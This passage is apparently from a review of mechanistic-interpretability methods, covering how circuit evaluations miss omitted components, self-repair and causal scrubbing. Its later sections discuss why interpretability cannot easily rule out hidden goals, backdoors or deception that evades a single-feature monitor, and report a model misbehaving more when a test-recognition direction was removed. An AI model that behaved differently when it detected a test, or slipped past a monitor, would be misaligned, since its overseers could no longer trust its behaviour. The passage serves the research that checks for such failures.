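The full model does worse as "Mary" appears more often, but the original circuit's performance hardly changes and ends up far better than that of the model it is meant to explain. This happens because Wang and colleagues' circuit includes the heads that detect repeated names, but only the connections that reach them from the second "John". The test replaces the corresponding connections from "Mary" with averages, so the circuit gets no information that "Mary" is also repeated.

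In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much, which steers the name movers towards the correct answer. The experimental procedure causes this shift, and so in effect produces the correct answer itself.

Nainani and colleagues searched again on the new prompts and found that GPT-2 still used all 26 heads. The original circuit had 110 connections. On prompts with two "Mary"s, restoring 10 connections from the second one lowered the circuit's score to 77% of the model's. On prompts with three, restoring another 10 as well lowered the score to 79%.

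Leaving these connections out was correct on the original template, because "Mary" appeared only once there and so they had little effect on the answer. On the new prompts, they account for much of the model's difficulty. A whole component can also be unnecessary on one template but matter on other prompts. For example, a head that handles passive sentences could have no effect on a template of active ones, and ablation would correctly show that it is unnecessary for those prompts.

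This case also shows a drawback of specifying positions in a circuit. A circuit that did not distinguish positions would have included the repetition-detecting heads at every name, and would probably have behaved more like the model when "Mary" was repeated. Restricting a connection to the positions where it matters makes a circuit more accurate on the template, but it also leaves out more of what the model may use on other sentences.

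Nainani and colleagues found the missing connections by writing prompts on which the circuit's supposed rule should fail. More prompts from the same template would not have revealed them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes running a search on many random subsets of a dataset and keeping only the parts of the circuit that appear reliably, which guarantees that small changes to the dataset won't alter them. This should remove much of the noise that Makou and colleagues found between searches. But if "Mary" appears only once in every prompt in the dataset, no subset will include a prompt where it appears twice.

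## Testing what an omission leaves out

Prompts designed to make a circuit fail can expose missing connections, but a researcher has to think of those prompts first. Most papers rely on general scores that compare the circuit with the full model. These scores measure how well the retained parts reproduce a behaviour, but are much less informative about what the analysis left out.

### Faithful but incomplete

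Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging their indirect-object circuit. Let M be the full model and C the circuit. F(X) is the average logit difference when the parts in X run normally and all other parts output their average values. X∖K is X without the parts in K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of parts of C.
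- Minimality: for every part v of C, there should be a set K of other parts of C that makes |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| large.

A complete circuit therefore has to match the model both when it is intact and when the same parts are missing from each.

Suppose two heads, a and b, can each supply the right name, and the score is 1 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. The circuit {a} is perfectly faithful because it scores 1, just like the full model. Ablating either head alone from the full model doesn't change the score because the other head still works, so someone who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither matters.

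The completeness test detects the omission of b from the circuit {a}. Removing K = {a} leaves the circuit empty, so it scores 0, but the full model without a still scores 1. The circuit {a, b} passes this test. It is also minimal, because removing a changes the score once b is gone.

Guaranteeing that a circuit has no unnecessary parts doesn't solve this problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that its search returns a circuit that would stop being faithful if it lost any single part, and {a} meets that standard. Another common check, which works better here, is to remove the whole circuit from the full model and see whether the behaviour collapses, as Khadka (2026) does in *MechRL*. This is the completeness test with K = C, and {a} fails it.

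Testing every subset K is rarely practical, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search for the worst case. The random sets and classes produced only small discrepancies, but the greedy search found a set with a discrepancy of 3.09, or 87% of the model's full logit difference.

They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the circuit they published, but tests on random sets of components easily showed that it was incomplete. Choosing by faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the simpler circuit, despite its known omissions.

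### Self-repair

Two heads don't have to be interchangeable for ablation to mislead, because later parts can partly make up for the loss through self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on it. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so ablation underestimates the head's direct contribution by more than half.

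In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. After a removal, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability), lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit. The model compensated even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout was the reason GPT-2 learned to compensate.

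Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, meaning that when they removed an attention head, later parts of the model compensated for some of the loss. The amount varied so much from token to token that researchers can't apply a standard correction, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They attribute perhaps 30% of the effect to normalization.

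A part that becomes active only after an ablation is easy to omit by mistake. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing GPT-2 small's three name movers and eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

One method for finding backup heads measures each head's effect in the intact model and again with the name movers removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranks a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model. Adding the heads it selected to an incomplete circuit reduced the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

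Gong and colleagues also prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activations and gradients in the intact model, and no effect when removed. No score calculated from this information can then distinguish them, however many prompts from the same distribution the researcher uses. The conditional method can distinguish them, but only if the researcher already knows which other parts to remove first.

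Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups are dormant. They studied four models that judge whether statements are true or false, in which one or two neurons carry just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting the signal in these neurons, they varied it. At λ = 1 the neurons had their normal values, at λ = −1 they had their values for the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 they were halfway between. The contribution of a later part r to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

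E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Suppose own_r is 0.5 and γ_r is −1. In the normal run, the part contributes −0.5, against the verdict. With the signal removed, it contributes 0.5. The part follows the same rule in both runs, although an ablation experiment would seem to show a backup switching on. The researchers found a reliable slope for 68 of 81 later parts, and it was negative for 52 of those 68. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the rule, all with negative slopes.

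If this account is right, many backups can be seen in the intact model, where they lower the right answer's score. However, the researchers chose the 81 parts for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsity, and three of the ten indirect-object heads didn't fit the account. Some backups may therefore be dormant in the intact model.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes a stricter test. An explanation implies that some information doesn't matter at some points in the model. The test replaces all of that information at once with values from another input. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

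Redwood applied the test to two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model, using texts that ended in tokens where induction tends to help. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when these heads received an unrelated text. The difference of 0.053 is what the explanation has to account for, so

loss recovered = (0.213 − loss after scrubbing) / 0.053

In the standard explanation, the queries and values come from the token embeddings, and the keys come from the previous-token head. When the researchers tested these claims separately, the claim about values recovered 90% of the loss, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. All three together recovered only 35%. They then revised the explanation four times, as *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports:

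| What the explanation allows the induction heads to use | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The standard explanation | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from an unrelated text | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 76% |
| Also the real attention patterns of four first-layer heads | 91% |
| As in the 76% version, but with three of those heads treated as attending only to the current token when forming queries | 86% |

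The third row allows matching on more than one token. In "Dursley", for instance, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier occurrence. The last two rows cover heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, attending to a copy gives nearly the same result as attending to the token itself, so the last version can treat the two as equivalent.

The standard explanation of induction describes a real route, but on this test it leaves out almost two thirds of what the heads contribute. The test used a model with no MLP layers, the kind in which researchers thought they understood induction best.

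A higher percentage doesn't always mean a better explanation. The 91% version leaves four heads unrestricted, so it makes fewer claims than the 86% version. An explanation that rules out nothing would recover 100%. The score is also an average, so errors on different texts can cancel out.

### How the choice of test changes the score

A circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%. The score could move above 100% or below 0% when the test replaced connections instead of whole heads, took the replacement values from a single prompt instead of an average, or ablated at every token position.

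The order of averaging also affects the measured percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%.

Some of these differences reflect different questions. The same paper examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only information about position. Setting it to zero breaks the program, but replacing it with its value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

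In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) challenge the use of faithfulness to choose between circuits. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and scored faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's on one set of prompts. On a separate set, they measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer or, in the year task, a valid year. Among circuits from four automatic search methods, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the second measure in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

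Choosing at random would go wrong about half the time, so the score is still useful. The two measures should also disagree sometimes, because a small shift in probabilities can change the top answer when two answers are nearly tied. But the errors can be large. On the year task, the researchers compared edited versions of the known circuit. When they replaced omitted signals with zeros, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, and in those pairs that circuit did worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points. When they used values from other prompts instead of zeros, the figures were 4.4% of pairs and 1.2 points.

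Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the changed inputs that the retained parts receive during the test. A circuit can score well because it still works with the replacement values, even if it describes the intact model poorly. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 persistent cases, the ranking reversed in 96. They had selected these cases, so the 96% doesn't apply to all errors, but it shows that the replacement values can determine the result. The test relies on the assumption that the retained parts work the same way without the rest of the model.

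### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour should reproduce the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the indirect-object task with one circuit found by hand and three found by automatic methods. With mean ablation, the circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

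Average scores barely change when a circuit fails to reproduce the model's errors, because the model is so rarely wrong. GPT-2 small made 225 errors on the 26,000 prompts in one test set, so a circuit that corrected all of them but otherwise matched the model would still give the same answer on more than 99% of prompts.

The omitted heads caused many of the model's errors. When the researchers added 63 combinations of head and position to the hand-made circuit, its agreement with the model's errors on new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of a similar kind and simply biasing the circuit towards the wrong name both did worse. In one case, the restored heads changed the name movers' queries, and the circuit then answered "Courtney" instead of "Sara", as the model had.

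A model's errors may mostly be near-ties between answers, which are hard for any approximation to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. The difference in how well circuits matched the two shrank or disappeared on several multiple-choice tests, but not on the indirect-object task. Results also varied by task and method, and one automatically found circuit for completing Python documentation matched 69.4% of the model's errors but only 65.6% of its correct answers. Still, explaining why the model fails on the indirect-object task required heads that had seemed unnecessary on average.

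### Several explanations that pass the same tests

A circuit can pass its tests even when many other circuits would pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways.

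XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which are different algorithms with different intermediate results. The researchers started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 places that passed a test of matching interventions, and each algorithm had at least one perfect match.

Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by neurons that do no harm, so there are probably fewer than 85 distinct possible mechanisms. But choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros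 from ones, the last layers still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Nobody can repeat this count on a language model, but Makou and colleagues' work on repeated searches shows that different circuits can pass the same tests there too. Méloux and colleagues accept that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control behaviour. It matters more when a researcher argues that a model works one way and therefore not another, because an explanation of the other way might also have passed the same tests.

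### Claims of presence and claims of absence

Researchers make a claim of presence when they say that a model contains something, such as a path that contributes to an answer, and a claim of absence when they say that nothing else contributes or that the model has no mechanism of a certain kind.

One sound experiment can show that a path contributes to a model's answer. For example, if changing the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers changes the answer, that path contributes, whatever the MLP layers also do. Researchers still have to check that their intervention didn't create the effect, as it can with parasite features, and they may revise their view of what the path carries. But finding a second path wouldn't refute the claim that the first one contributes.

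A claim that a model lacks some mechanism covers every part of the model, in every combination and on every relevant input, so a restricted analysis can't establish it alone. For example, two models could have identical attention heads, but one could also have an MLP neuron that fires only on a secret phrase and then changes the answer. On ordinary prompts, an analysis of the heads gives the same result for both models, so that result can't be evidence that the neuron is missing.

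Ablating the MLP layers on those prompts wouldn't reveal the neuron either, because it is inactive and removing it changes nothing. A high faithfulness score would show only that the omitted parts aren't needed on the tested prompts. In the example with two interchangeable heads, head b isn't needed, but it can still produce the behaviour.

An attribution graph uses error nodes to mark what the transcoders failed to capture, but it doesn't mark the effects left out by freezing attention patterns. A reader could easily take a missing arrow as evidence that one word doesn't influence another.

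Researchers can support narrower claims of absence by testing the omitted parts directly. Elhage and colleagues measured the combined effect of all paths through two heads, including paths that nobody had examined, but only on one small model's average loss. In GPT-2 small, a researcher could remove each of the 118 heads outside the indirect-object circuit, and each of the 6,903 pairs of those heads, and report the largest effect on a given set of prompts. The result would be useful, but it wouldn't cover groups of three heads or other prompts.

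Many important safety claims are claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden goal, that it contains no backdoor (a trigger that makes it misbehave), or that training has removed some dangerous knowledge. A monitor that tracks one "deception" feature also depends on such a claim, because it is reliable only if the model can't deceive people without activating that feature. In the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, subtracting a direction associated with recognizing tests made the model misbehave more often. This supports a claim of presence, that the direction helps suppress misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that nothing else does.

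Self-repair makes it especially risky to claim that a model has lost knowledge. If a model stops giving dangerous answers after researchers disable one circuit, a backup circuit may still produce them under other conditions.

### Proving a limit on what the omitted parts can do

A proof about a model's performance can cover parts of the model that nobody understands by assuming that they reduce performance as much as possible. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layer. The models take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

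The simplest proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. A shorter proof must use knowledge of how the model works.

The head's QK circuit gives larger numbers more attention, with each increase of one multiplying the attention weight by about 3.4. The OV circuit copies the number the head attends to. By separating the model into the QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path, the researchers proved that they needed to check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers. The check took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every input, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

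Even shorter proofs relied more on the explanation. For example, they replaced the table of attention scores with its main component, which depends only on the size of the attended number, and assumed the worst case for the rest. The best of these needed about 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only about 70%. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually stronger when the main component accounted for more of the model's table. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a more accurate explanation allows a stronger guarantee and a simpler one allows a shorter proof.

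The main obstacle is that small unexplained remainders can add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, they had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. Their models had one layer and no normalization, so the problem is likely to be much worse in a language model.

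A guarantee about average accuracy is also too weak for most claims of absence. Even if accuracy is guaranteed to be at least 95.3%, the model could be wrong on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a single input is enough for a backdoor. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. That would probably make the method usable on larger models, but the estimate might not hold for a mechanism that stays inactive on typical inputs.
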